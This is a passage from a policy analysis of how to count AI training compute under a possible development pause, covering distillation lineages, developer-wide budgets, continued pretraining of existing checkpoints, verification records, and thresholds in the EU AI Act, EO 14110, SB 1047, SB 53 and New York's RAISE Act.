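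Existing proposals correspond to different rows. Casper and colleagues want to count everything a developer spends on a project, including its teacher models, which gives 1.4 × 10²⁶. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Erben and colleagues leave out the teacher's training and would count running the teacher only if its output is specific to the student. That includes probabilities the student learns from, for a total of 6 × 10²⁵, but not ordinary text that could train any model, for a total of 5 × 10²⁵. A developer could therefore lower its total by saving the teacher's text and discarding the probabilities. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that the EU's AI Act lists synthetic data among the things to count.

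Whether the teacher's compute should count depends on what the pause is for. *SERA* (2026), a paper on training coding agents, notes that a teacher's ability largely limits what its student can achieve. If the teacher already existed when the pause began, a student that only imitates it adds little to the most dangerous abilities available. A limit on the lineage total would then forbid a cheaper copy of an existing model.

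But the student in the example also goes through reinforcement learning, which can make it more capable than its teacher. It could then teach a third model, which could teach a fourth. Each run could stay below a per-run cap indefinitely, but the lineage total would grow with every generation until it reached the limit. This is the strongest reason to count teachers' compute, at least for teachers trained during the pause.

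### Double counting and shared teachers

Adding each teacher's total to its student's can count the same work twice. DeepSeek trained the released version of R1 from the same pretrained base as V3, so adding R1's full total to V3's would count V3's pretraining twice. Composer 2.5 is an even clearer case because it served as its own teacher during part of its training. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* explains that the developers gave one copy of the model a hint about a mistake and trained the model, without the hint, to match that copy's predictions.

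To avoid this, a regulator can trace a model's full lineage and count every training run and data-generation job in it once, even if that run or job contributed to the finished weights by several routes. The same method works for merged models, such as the largest *K2-Horizon* model, which the K2 Team built by merging five specialists trained from one checkpoint.

Shared teachers raise a different problem, because two students may train on the same teacher's data. *Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs* (2026), which measured the energy that distillation uses, describes experiments in which a teacher wrote each dataset once and students of several sizes then trained on it. Suppose the developer in the example trains a second, identical student on the same data. The teacher and data took 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and each student's own training took 5 × 10²⁵. With only one student, the total is 14 × 10²⁵ FLOP,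 which is over the cap. With two, splitting the shared work equally gives each student 4.5 × 10²⁵ + 5 × 10²⁵ = 9.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so training the second student would make the first one legal.

A cap on each model therefore has to count the full 9 × 10²⁵ toward both students, which brings each to 1.4 × 10²⁶. Those two totals add up to 2.8 × 10²⁶, although the developer used only 1.9 × 10²⁶, so regulators can't find a company's total compute by adding up its models' lineage totals.

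A lineage also has no clear starting point. The teacher model may itself have learned from another model, and ordinary web pages now contain a good deal of model-written text. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask what should happen if a model trained above a compute threshold discovers a more efficient design, and the developer uses that design to train a successor below the threshold. Human researchers may also have contributed to the discovery, and nobody has a method for dividing the credit between them and the model.

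### Failed runs and purchased data

Erben and colleagues leave out failed and discarded runs, but Casper and colleagues would count them, since developers often train several candidates and keep the best. If a company trains five candidates with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP each and releases one, its total is 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP under the narrow rule and 1.5 × 10²⁶ under the broad one. The broad rule fits a pause better, because picking the best candidate improves the result. However, it would penalise bad luck, since a developer whose first attempt crashed could use less compute on the second. A regulator could reduce this penalty by not counting work repeated after hardware faults, provided the logs show that the developer learned nothing from it.

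Purchases are hard to count because the buyer may not know how much compute went into them. Casper and colleagues would count purchased data and paid use of other companies' models, with estimates where necessary. Compute can be roughly estimated from the price. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that an hour on a chip comparable to the H100 costs between $1.50 and $3. At 40 per cent utilisation, the 10²⁵ FLOP of synthetic data in the example would cost $10 million to $21 million. An auditor could find a bill of that size in the accounts, but it would include the seller's profit, so a compute estimate based on it would be too high.

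Erben and colleagues worry about treating bought data differently from data a company makes itself, and recommend leaving out both kinds if the data is reusable. For a pause, counting both would be safer, because otherwise a developer could move a large part of its work to a supplier.

Casper and colleagues exclude the compute used to produce models and data that others have released openly for free, because anyone can use them and their compute is often impossible to trace. The student's total in the example would then drop to 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP if its teacher were another company's open model. They suggest still counting a developer's own recent releases, for instance those from the previous six months, so that developers can't release a half-finished model to avoid counting its compute.

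### Whether every operation should count equally

Epoch AI raises three objections to compute metrics. One is that distillation, synthetic data and reward models use compute outside the stages that regulators usually count. The lineage total can include that compute, but it doesn't address the other two objections, which are that some operations add more ability than others and that a deployed model's abilities depend on more than its training.

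Epoch AI illustrates the difference between operations by comparing GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI probably built on it. GPT-4o scored 48 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, and o1 scored 77 per cent. The reasoning training probably used less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pretraining compute, and Epoch AI estimates that the same amount of extra pretraining would have changed the score very little. But o1 also spent longer on each question, so the difference in scores doesn't measure the effect of training alone.

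One response would be to give reinforcement learning extra weight. In the worked example, the student's own training would reach the cap of 10²⁶ FLOP if each operation of reinforcement learning counted 3.5 times, since 3 + 3.5 × 2 = 10 in units of 10²⁵ FLOP. But nobody knows the right weight. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that reinforcement learning makes poor use of compute, because a model may work through a very long attempt and learn only whether its answer was right. A reply from Epoch AI objects that the data on this is thin and that the method has probably become much more efficient since o1. A weight based on either view could be out of date within months.

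Counting some operations more than others would also give developers a reason to relabel their work. The K2 Team already mixes records of agents carrying out tasks into the stage between pretraining and post-training, so where one stage ends and the next begins is partly the developer's choice. Counting every operation equally is crude, but a verifier can do it without deciding what each operation was for.

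The objection about deployment applies however training compute is counted. Epoch AI gives the example of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, which makes a model much more useful by connecting it to other software, without further training. A developer could keep adding such tools throughout a pause on training.

### Records a verifier would need

A lineage total requires the chip logs and checkpoint records needed for a stage total, plus a record of where each input came from. For each dataset, the developer would have to record which model wrote it and how many tokens that model produced, including discarded tokens. The developer would need the same records for each teacher model. Casper and colleagues propose an itemised report that auditors could check, with reasons for every estimate and exemption.

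The *K2-Horizon* release shows that a developer can keep such records. It includes 380 checkpoints, the logs of 58 training runs, the pretraining data and the code that produced it. A commercial developer probably wouldn't publish all this, but it could show equivalent records to an inspector in confidence.

Chip measurements cannot replace these records. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on self-reported compute figures from developers, with no independent way to check for distillation. Software has identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy when nobody was trying to evade detection. But a chip performs the same operations whether it generates text for a customer or for training a student model, and only the records show where the text went.

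An outsider may not know which model a product started from. Cursor confirmed the origin of Composer 2 only after users noticed references to Kimi. Erben and colleagues doubt that an auditor could tell whether a dataset contains synthetic text, let alone which model generated it. A developer that leaves a teacher model out of its records could therefore escape notice unless its chips had done more work than the records account for.

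### A budget for the whole developer

A single compute budget for all the training a developer does in a given period avoids most of these problems. Each operation counts once, when the chips perform it, so nobody has to trace a model's lineage or divide a teacher model's compute between its students. Failed runs count too. Ball and Ramakrishnan favour rules for companies over rules for models, and suggest annual spending on research or compute as a trigger for regulation. The same total could serve as a limit in a pause, though their proposal is not for one.

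A developer-wide budget would also cover far more of the work that leads to new models. Denain and Wu estimate that the final training of released models took 9.6 per cent of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024. For two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, they estimate 22.6 and 12.3 per cent over roughly the following year. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. These are shares of spending, and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the operations.

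A developer could stay within a calendar-year compute budget by splitting its work across two years. If the developer in the worked example trained the teacher in December and did everything else in January, it would use 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the first year and 6 × 10²⁵ in the second, both within an annual budget of 10²⁶. If the budget applied to any twelve consecutive months, the full 1.4 × 10²⁶ would count and the developer would exceed it.

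The main drawback of a developer-wide budget is that it would restrict ordinary work. A company that trained fifty modest models with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP each would use up a budget of 10²⁶ without coming near the frontier. Denain and Wu estimate that MiniMax's video generator, Hailuo 02, took about 40 per cent of the company's spending on final training runs in 2025. Under a developer-wide budget, that work would compete with the company's language models for the same compute allowance. Exempting video or other specialised models would help, but the regulator would again have to decide what each run was for.

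A single budget for every company would also affect them unequally. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, while MiniMax spent $141 million in the twelve months to September 2025. A limit tight enough to slow OpenAI might not affect MiniMax. Setting each budget as a fraction of past use would spread the burden more evenly, but it would reward the companies that had used the most compute before the baseline date.

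*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) objects to rules based on a developer's size because small companies such as DeepSeek can produce influential and potentially risky models. A compute budget for every developer would cover those companies, but any of them could use its whole budget on one large model, so each model would need a cap as well.

The verifier now has to separate training from everything else a company's chips do, rather than trace models. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure between July and September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. At $2 an hour per chip, that would rent enough H100s to perform about 7 × 10²⁷ FLOP at 40 per cent utilisation. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would have taken about 1.4 per cent of this, so a small error in separating research from serving customers could hide it. Financial accounts are not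 nearly precise enough to prevent such an error. A verifier would need access to the company's own records of what each group of chips was doing, which is the kind of access the AI Futures Project wants outside auditors to have.

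## Training an existing model further

A compute budget limits what a developer does during a pause, but every large developer would enter the pause with models it has already trained. The rules of a pause therefore have to specify whether developers may resume training from checkpoints made before the baseline date, and how much training they may add. Training such a checkpoint on additional general data is called continued pretraining.

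### Why resuming works

The main technical obstacle to resuming is the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Developers usually raise it quickly at the start of a run and then lower it gradually, often to a tenth of its peak, so that the model settles. A model resumed at that low rate would learn slowly from new data. *Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2023) studies the usual remedy, which is to raise the rate again for the new data, called re-warming. Bigger steps also overwrite some of what the model learned earlier. To limit this, developers mix some old data into the new, which is called replay.

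*Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024) compares this recipe with training from scratch. The researchers trained a 10-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens of English text, then on another 300 billion tokens from a different English collection, with 5 per cent replay. Its average test score and its loss (the prediction error that training reduces) were about the same as those of a model trained from scratch on both collections. By the parameter formula, the second stage took 1.8 × 10²² FLOP, while training from scratch took 3.6 × 10²². The recipe also worked for a 405-million-parameter model that moved from English to German, though it needed 25 per cent replay.

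These runs used thousands of times less compute than training a frontier model, but companies also build commercial models by training older base models further, as Cursor did with Kimi K2.5. A checkpoint made before a pause therefore keeps most of the value of the compute used to train it.

Developers can also enlarge a trained model by adding layers, often copies of existing ones, or by widening the layers it has, and then continue training it. *Stacking Your Transformers* (Du et al., 2024) describes a model with 7 billion parameters built by stacking copies of a smaller trained model. The larger model needed 194 billion tokens to reach the loss that a model of the same size trained from scratch reached after 300 billion. A rule that treats a model as new whenever its size changes would overlook what the larger model gained from the smaller one's training.

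Some training schedules make resuming easier still. *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* proposes "infinite" schedules, which hold the learning rate constant for most of training and lower it only when the developer wants a finished model. The developer can later return to a checkpoint from the constant phase and continue training without raising the learning rate again, so the run has no natural end. Erben and colleagues warn in *Training Compute Thresholds* that continuous training makes it increasingly ambiguous what counts as a separate "training run", so a ban on new runs might not stop a developer from continuing an old one.

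### Four ways to count the extra training

Suppose the limit is 10²⁶ FLOP. A developer enters the pause with a checkpoint trained with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and wants to add 2 × 10²⁵. Whether it may do so depends on how the pause treats earlier training:

| Rule | Comparison (FLOP) | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|
| Count only compute after the baseline date | 2 × 10²⁵ against a limit of 10²⁶ | yes |
| Add new compute to the model's past total | 1.1 × 10²⁶ against a limit of 10²⁶ | no |
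| Forbid additions above a third of the original compute | 2 × 10²⁵ against a limit of 3 × 10²⁵ | yes |
| Freeze the weights of listed models | 2 × 10²⁵ against a limit of zero | no |

Counting only new compute is the easiest rule to check, because the verifier doesn't need to know how much compute the checkpoint took. But it favours developers that already have strong models. The developer in the example could reach a total of 1.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, while a newcomer would have to stop at 10²⁶. The best models could keep improving, which most pauses are meant to prevent.

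A rule that adds new compute to the past total treats the two developers alike. However, models already above the limit, including the largest, could receive no further training. The rule also depends on past compute figures, which may be inaccurate. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) allow an error margin of 30 per cent in compute estimates. For the checkpoint in the example, that margin is 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than the developer wants to add.

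A limit set as a fraction of the original training compute allows the most further training for the largest models. The checkpoint in the example could receive up to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but a model trained with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP could receive only 10²⁴. This is the opposite of what a pause should do, unless a cap on total compute also applies.

### The EU's one-third rule

The EU also uses a fraction, but to decide who is responsible for a model that one company trained and another modified. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, the second company becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. It then has its own legal duties, mostly limited to documenting the modification. If the original was classed as having "systemic risk", the company must also assess and reduce the risks of the modified version.

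The Commission chose a fraction because training a larger model on the same data takes more compute, so a fixed limit would be easier to exceed with a large model than with a small one. The one-third figure is only indicative. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them and has been able to impose fines since August 2026.

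The one-third threshold does not apply when the original developer trains its own model further. The guidelines treat everything that developer does after the large pretraining run as part of the same model. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final versions, notes that the final text explicitly says only other companies can cross the threshold. A pause that borrowed this definition and restricted only new models would leave a large gap, because a developer could keep turning an old base into improved products, as OpenAI reportedly did with GPT-4o, without creating a "new" model.

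The EU avoids part of this problem by also counting cumulative training compute. To decide whether a model exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold for presuming systemic risk, a developer must include the compute used to produce any weights it started from. The EU uses this total to decide how strictly to regulate the model, and the fraction to decide whether a company that modifies it becomes a provider.

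If a second company made the addition in the example, it would use 22 per cent of the original compute and stay below the one-third cutoff. But the company might be unable to find out or estimate the original compute. In that case, the guidelines set the cutoff at a third of the relevant legal threshold. For a model with systemic risk, that is 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the addition would be six times that amount. A pause could use the same rule, so that a developer without records of the original compute would be allowed to add less training.

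When the European Commission wrote the guidelines, it expected few modifications to use as much as a third of the original model's training compute. By Cursor's own figures, the further training for both of its Composer models used far more than that.

The EU's transitional rules also show how a baseline date can exempt later work. Developers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Under the guidelines, this extension covers a model's entire lifecycle, which seems to include any training the same developer adds after the baseline date. A similar clause in a pause would let developers keep improving their existing models, which the baseline date was supposed to prevent.

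### SB 1047's limit for fine-tuned models

SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, set a fixed threshold for further training. The bill would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of more than $100 million. A company that fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have become the developer of a new covered model. A model fine-tuned with less compute would generally have counted as a derivative, and the original developer would have kept certain duties for it.

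The compute limit mattered more than the cost limit. At $2 an hour for an H100 and 40 per cent utilisation, 3 × 10²⁵ operations cost about $42 million, so a company would have spent $10 million long before reaching the compute limit.

For a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, the EU limit is a third of the original compute, or 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is close to California's. For a model trained with ten times as much compute, the EU limit rises to 3.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, while California's would have stayed the same. A fixed limit suits a pause better because it does not let developers add more compute to the largest models than to smaller ones.

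The checkpoint in the example shows a gap in the bill. At 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP it was not a covered model, so the fine-tuning limit did not apply to it. The extra training would bring the total to 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, above the main threshold, but the bill did not specify whether to add the two amounts. This would have been especially unclear if one company had trained the checkpoint and another had trained it further. A pause with separate limits for new and existing models needs a rule for further training that takes a model over the main limit.

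### MIRI's cap on older models

MIRI's draft agreement bans new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and post-training runs above 10²³ FLOP. It classes any training of a model created before the agreement as post-training, so a developer that continued to pretrain an old checkpoint would come under the lower cap, whatever it called the work. The addition in the example is 200 times that cap.

Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Developers have openly released the weights of many of them, so a treaty cannot stop people from running them, but Scher and colleagues think it could stop large modifications. A lower cap on further training of these models makes sense because they already exceed the limit for new ones.

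MIRI's cap would forbid even some ordinary fine-tuning. Erben and colleagues roughly estimate that Meta used 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP to fine-tune Llama 3.1 405B on examples, which is about 1 per cent of the model's pretraining compute and three and a half times the cap. They also report that DeepSeek devoted about 20 per cent of R1's compute to post-training. R1's total was about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so its post-training used about 8 × 10²³ FLOP, or eight times the cap.

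Scher and colleagues explain that the lower cap is meant for models that predate the agreement, but the draft's definition of post-training also includes later training of new models. Inspectors could approve a new pretraining run of 7 × 10²³ FLOP. If the developer instead used 5 × 10²³ FLOP for pretraining and 2 × 10²³ for reinforcement learning, the second stage would be illegal, although the total is the same. The draft also leaves open whether a model that is half-trained when the agreement takes effect counts as "created", which would determine which cap applies to the rest of its training.

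The lower cap is also harder to enforce. An unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s would need two years to reach the main cap but only 73 days to reach the lower cap of 10²³ FLOP. Anyone with such a cluster could download an open model and train it past the lower cap.

### Repeated additions and safety fixes

A limit on each addition of compute does little if developers can make repeated additions. Under a one-third rule, a developer could add just under a third of the model's original compute, treat the result as a new original, and then add just under a third of the larger total. Eight rounds would multiply the model's compute by almost ten, since (4/3)⁸ ≈ 10. The checkpoint in the example would go from 9 × 10²⁵ to nearly 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP without breaking the rule. The EU's one-third rule does not specify how to treat a series of modifications. A pause could prevent this by applying the limit to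 all compute added since the baseline date, measured against the compute the model had on that date.

MIRI's cap has a similar weakness because it applies to each run separately. Ten runs of 9 × 10²² FLOP on the same model would add 9 × 10²³ FLOP, nine times the cap for one run. Inspectors could refuse these runs, but they couldn't refuse runs below 10²² FLOP. A hundred runs just under that size could add almost 10²⁴ FLOP. Counting all training that descends from one old checkpoint as a single run would close this gap.

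Further training with a small share of a model's original compute can greatly improve a chosen skill. Erben and colleagues cite a model with 1.3 billion parameters that improved from 45 to 68 per cent on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, after further training with about 2 per cent of its original compute. The model was small, the skill was narrow, and the training data was made for the purpose, so a frontier model might not gain as much. Erben and colleagues would let developers leave operations out of detailed tracking if they make up less than 20 per cent of total training compute, unless a regulator asks about them. The addition in the example makes up 18 per cent of the final total and could fall under this exemption, which is far too generous for a pause.

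A freeze avoids the problem of small additions, but it blocks work that few people would want to stop. Developers retrain models to make them refuse dangerous requests, to correct harmful advice and to update their knowledge. They can do some of this without changing the weights, by filtering outputs, rewriting the model's instructions or connecting it to a search engine. But someone who steals the weights can run the model without these measures. Losing the ability to retrain for six weeks would do little harm, but MIRI's pause could last for decades.

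One compromise is to allow a small amount of training compute for updates. Erben and colleagues estimate that training Llama 3.1 405B on one example of about 1,000 tokens takes 2.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. A safety fix with 100,000 examples would take 2.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and an allowance of 10²² FLOP would cover about four million examples. Reinforcement learning would use up the allowance faster, because the compute used to generate attempts would count too.

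The allowance would have to cover all updates combined, and a developer could still use it to train new skills. To detect this, the verifier would need to inspect the training data and test the model before and after each update. MIRI's draft instead lets its technical body grant exceptions based on its judgement of the work rather than the amount of training involved.

### What the verifier has to establish

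To apply any of these rules, a verifier has to find out which weights a run started from, how much training the developer added, and when.

Training logs can quickly show whether a run started from an existing model. A language model with random weights assigns roughly equal probability to every token in its vocabulary, so with 100,000 tokens its loss starts at about 11.5, the natural logarithm of 100,000. If the loss starts near 2, the model has almost certainly been trained before.

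The verifier can identify the checkpoint by its cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents. Any change to the file changes the hash. Developers would register the hashes of their checkpoints on the baseline date. For each later run, the verifier would recalculate the hash of the starting file and repeat a few training steps to see whether they give the recorded results. Under a freeze, hashes would also show whether the model serving customers had changed, but not whether someone had trained a copy elsewhere. Converting a model to a more compact number format changes its hash without any training, so the verifier would have to check such conversions separately.

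If the records are missing, the verifier can compare the model's weights with those of its suspected source. A fine-tuned model's weights tend to stay close to its source's, whereas models that start from different random weights usually end up with very different weights. The comparison becomes less reliable after extensive further training.

The verifier should use chip logs that begin at the registered checkpoint to measure the added compute. The parameter formula can provide a second estimate, but only if the verifier applies it separately to each stage. For example, training a model with 500 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the developer then doubles the model's size and trains it on another 3.3 trillion tokens, the second stage adds 2 × 10²⁵, for a total of 1.1 × 10²⁶. A verifier who applied the final size to all the tokens would get 2 × 10²⁶, nearly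 twice the true figure.

A registered hash also proves that the file existed by the date the developer registered it. For a run already in progress, a checkpoint registered on the baseline date separates the old compute from the new. The pause could treat any unregistered checkpoint as new and count all the compute behind it, which would give developers a reason to register all their checkpoints. For an openly released model, the publication date serves the same purpose as a registration date. But anyone may have a copy of such a model, so the verifier would have to look for further training wherever there are enough chips to do it.

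## Compute and cost thresholds in current and past laws

Governments have been writing compute thresholds into law since 2023. Each measure below requires a company that crosses its compute threshold to report to a government, test its model or take safety precautions, but none forbids the training. The measures are still useful for drafting a pause because they define which compute counts, when a duty begins and who supplies the figures.

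| Law | Threshold for a model (operations) | Second test | What follows | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for biological data | none | reports to the federal government | ended in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | none | notification, risk assessment, security | in force, with fines since August 2026 |
| California SB 1047 | 10²⁶ | compute cost above $100 million | safety plan, shutdown capability, audits | never became law |
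| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | revenue above $500 million for the fullest duties | published safety framework, incident reports | in force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | 10²⁶ | revenue above $500 million for the fullest duties | safety protocols, transparency | takes effect in January 2027 |

### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. The law journal article *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes it as the first working example of a compute threshold. The order (Federal Register, 2023) required companies to report on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations, or more than 10²³ if the model was trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as DNA. Owners of large clusters also had to report each cluster's location and computing power. A cluster counted if its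 machines shared one data centre, had network links faster than 100 gigabits per second, and had a theoretical peak of 10²⁰ operations per second.

The reports on models covered current and planned training, the security of the weights, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm. The duty applied to companies "demonstrating an intent" to develop such a model, but the threshold referred to a model that "was trained" above the limit. Taken alone, "was trained" would have delayed the duty until the run was over, so a pause needs to use the planned total compute throughout.

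The order did not specify which stages of training to count. Epoch AI interprets it as covering pretraining and post-training but not synthetic data generation. The thresholds were provisional, since the Commerce Department could replace them at any time.

The cluster threshold equals the peak speed of 100,000 H100s with 16-bit numbers, or 50,000 with 8-bit numbers. The order did not specify which format to use, but a cluster of 40,000 H100s falls below the threshold either way. At 40 per cent utilisation with 16-bit numbers, that cluster could complete 10²⁶ operations in 72 days. An American developer would have had to report a model trained with that many operations, even though the cluster was exempt.

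The order told the Commerce Department to propose a rule requiring cloud companies to report training by foreign customers. By default, the rule would cover only runs that both exceeded 10²⁶ operations and used a cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations per second. A run by a foreign customer renting 40,000 H100s would not have been reported, because the cluster was below the speed threshold. A pause that limits both total compute and speed should therefore forbid any run that exceeds either limit.

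President Trump revoked the order when he took office in January 2025.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The phrase means capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The company that develops the model and puts it on the EU market must then evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure.

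A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The Commission expects providers to estimate the total before the main pretraining run starts, because they have to set aside the chips by then. They report the estimate to two significant figures and explain how they reached it. A provider whose estimate falls below the threshold must keep checking the estimate throughout the model's life.

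A provider can contest the presumption by arguing that its model is not among the most advanced, and it may use forecast test results if the model is unfinished. The provider bears the burden of proof, and the safety duties apply while the Commission decides. Safety measures do not help its case, because the Commission considers a risk to exist even when it is well managed. The Commission can also designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

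The Commission's counting rules start from a broad principle, which is to include all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. They then make several exceptions:

| Counted | Left out |
|---|---|
| pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | tests of the finished model |
| private synthetic data, including discarded drafts | synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| training of weights that the developer merges or starts from | training of teacher models used in distillation |
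| | training of reward models |
| | experiments that only teach researchers something |

If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, the compute used to generate all 100 counts. The student model in the earlier example used 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for its own training and 1 × 10²⁵ for synthetic data, and its teacher was trained with 8 × 10²⁵. Under the guidelines, the student's total is 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which excludes the teacher's training. If the developer published the synthetic data, the total would drop to 5 × 10²⁵, because the Commission considers such data hard to tell apart from other public text. Both totals exceed a threshold of 10²⁵, but under a ban at 5.5 × 10²⁵, the developer could make the model legal by publishing the data.

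A pause that copied the exception for experiments would exempt most of the research that leads to the next model.

The Commission can change the threshold without a new law. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben et al.) recommends using the threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and according to Ansari, Erben and colleagues would raise it to 10²⁶ FLOP. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass 10²⁵ FLOP within months and that the Commission had not committed to an update. An outdated threshold means more paperwork under the present law for companies that are no longer near the frontier, but it would outlaw their models under a ban.

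A pause would also have to apply to models that nobody sells. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. But *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns companies not to assume that a model they keep in-house is outside the Act. A pause can avoid this uncertainty by applying to training itself.

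### California and New York

SB 1047 would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol. The bill also forbade releasing a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This provision came closer to a ban than anything else in these texts, but it depended on a judgement of risk and did not limit the size of model a developer could train. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous.

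State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and its successor, SB 53, describes the first as a liability law and the second as a transparency law, according to the United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency*. SB 53 keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations and drops the cost test. The operations counted include those used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, as Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains. A model can therefore cross the threshold long after its release. SB 53 does not mention synthetic data or teacher models, so the student model above would probably count as using 5 × 10²⁵ operations.

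SB 53 applies to a developer that has trained such a model or has begun training and intends to exceed the threshold. It does not require the developer to notify the state before training starts. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025) lists the main duties as publishing a safety framework, posting a report before releasing a new model, sending assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's emergency office, and reporting critical safety incidents. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year have the most extensive duties.

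New York's RAISE Act originally used a more elaborate test. Under the version Governor Hochul signed in December 2025, a model counted as a frontier model if its training used more than 10²⁶ operations and the compute cost more than $100 million. A model distilled from a frontier model also counted if its own compute cost more than $5 million, according to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The law applied to "large developers", defined as those that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute for such models.

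That last condition was redundant for most companies, since one full-size frontier model already cost more than $100 million. It made a difference only for companies that trained just distilled models. A company that distilled ten models at $8 million each would have spent $80 million, so the law would not have covered it, even though each model met the law's definition of a frontier model.

Hochul signed amendments on 27 March 2026 that bring the law close to California's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The threshold is still 10²⁶ operations, and Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* confirms that this count includes later training of an earlier model. A developer now counts as large if its revenue is above $500 million. New York also dropped its separate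 rule for distilled models when it adopted California's definition. That rule was the only one in these laws that covered a model because of the teacher model it was distilled from. A cap on lineage compute is meant to close the gap left for distilled models.

The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both state laws may face a federal challenge. An executive order directs federal agencies to contest state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

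### How a cost test moves the line

A cost test exempts developers with small budgets, but the law must specify how to price the computing. SB 1047 used the average market price of cloud computing at the start of training, as the developer reasonably assessed it. A company that owned its chips would have used this rental price instead of its own costs. Salaries, data and failed experiments would not have counted toward the total.

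At 40 per cent utilisation with 16-bit numbers, 10²⁶ operations take about 69 million hours on an H100. At $2 an hour they cost $139 million, so any run above the compute threshold also passes the cost test. Once the price drops below $1.44 an hour, some runs above 10²⁶ operations cost less than $100 million. Faster arithmetic has the same effect, and so the two tests can disagree even at $2 an hour:

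| Training run | H100-hours | Cost at $2 an hour | Above 10²⁶ operations? | Above $100 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, 16-bit, 40% utilisation | 83 million | $167 million | yes | yes |
| 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, 8-bit, 40% utilisation | 42 million | $83 million | yes | no |
| 8 × 10²⁵ operations, 16-bit, 25% utilisation | 89 million | $178 million | no | yes |

SB 1047 would have covered only the 16-bit run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, because a model had to exceed both the compute and the cost threshold. The 8-bit run would probably produce a model about as capable, but it would not have been covered because its developer used its chips more efficiently. The smallest run is the most expensive because its developer paid for chips that were idle much of the time.

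The choice of price matters as much as the training method. At the $1.50 to $3 an hour that Denain and Wu assumed, the 8-bit run costs between $63 million and $125 million, so a developer could decide whether the law applied by choosing which price offers to average.

Falling prices then raise the effective threshold every year. Suppose the cost of an operation falls by 30 per cent a year. At the start, $100 million pays for 7.2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is below the compute threshold, so the compute threshold sets the limit. The same sum pays for 1.03 × 10²⁶ operations after one year and 2.1 × 10²⁶ after three. A developer could by then train with twice the original limit without exceeding the cost threshold. SB 1047 would also have raised the $100 million with inflation.

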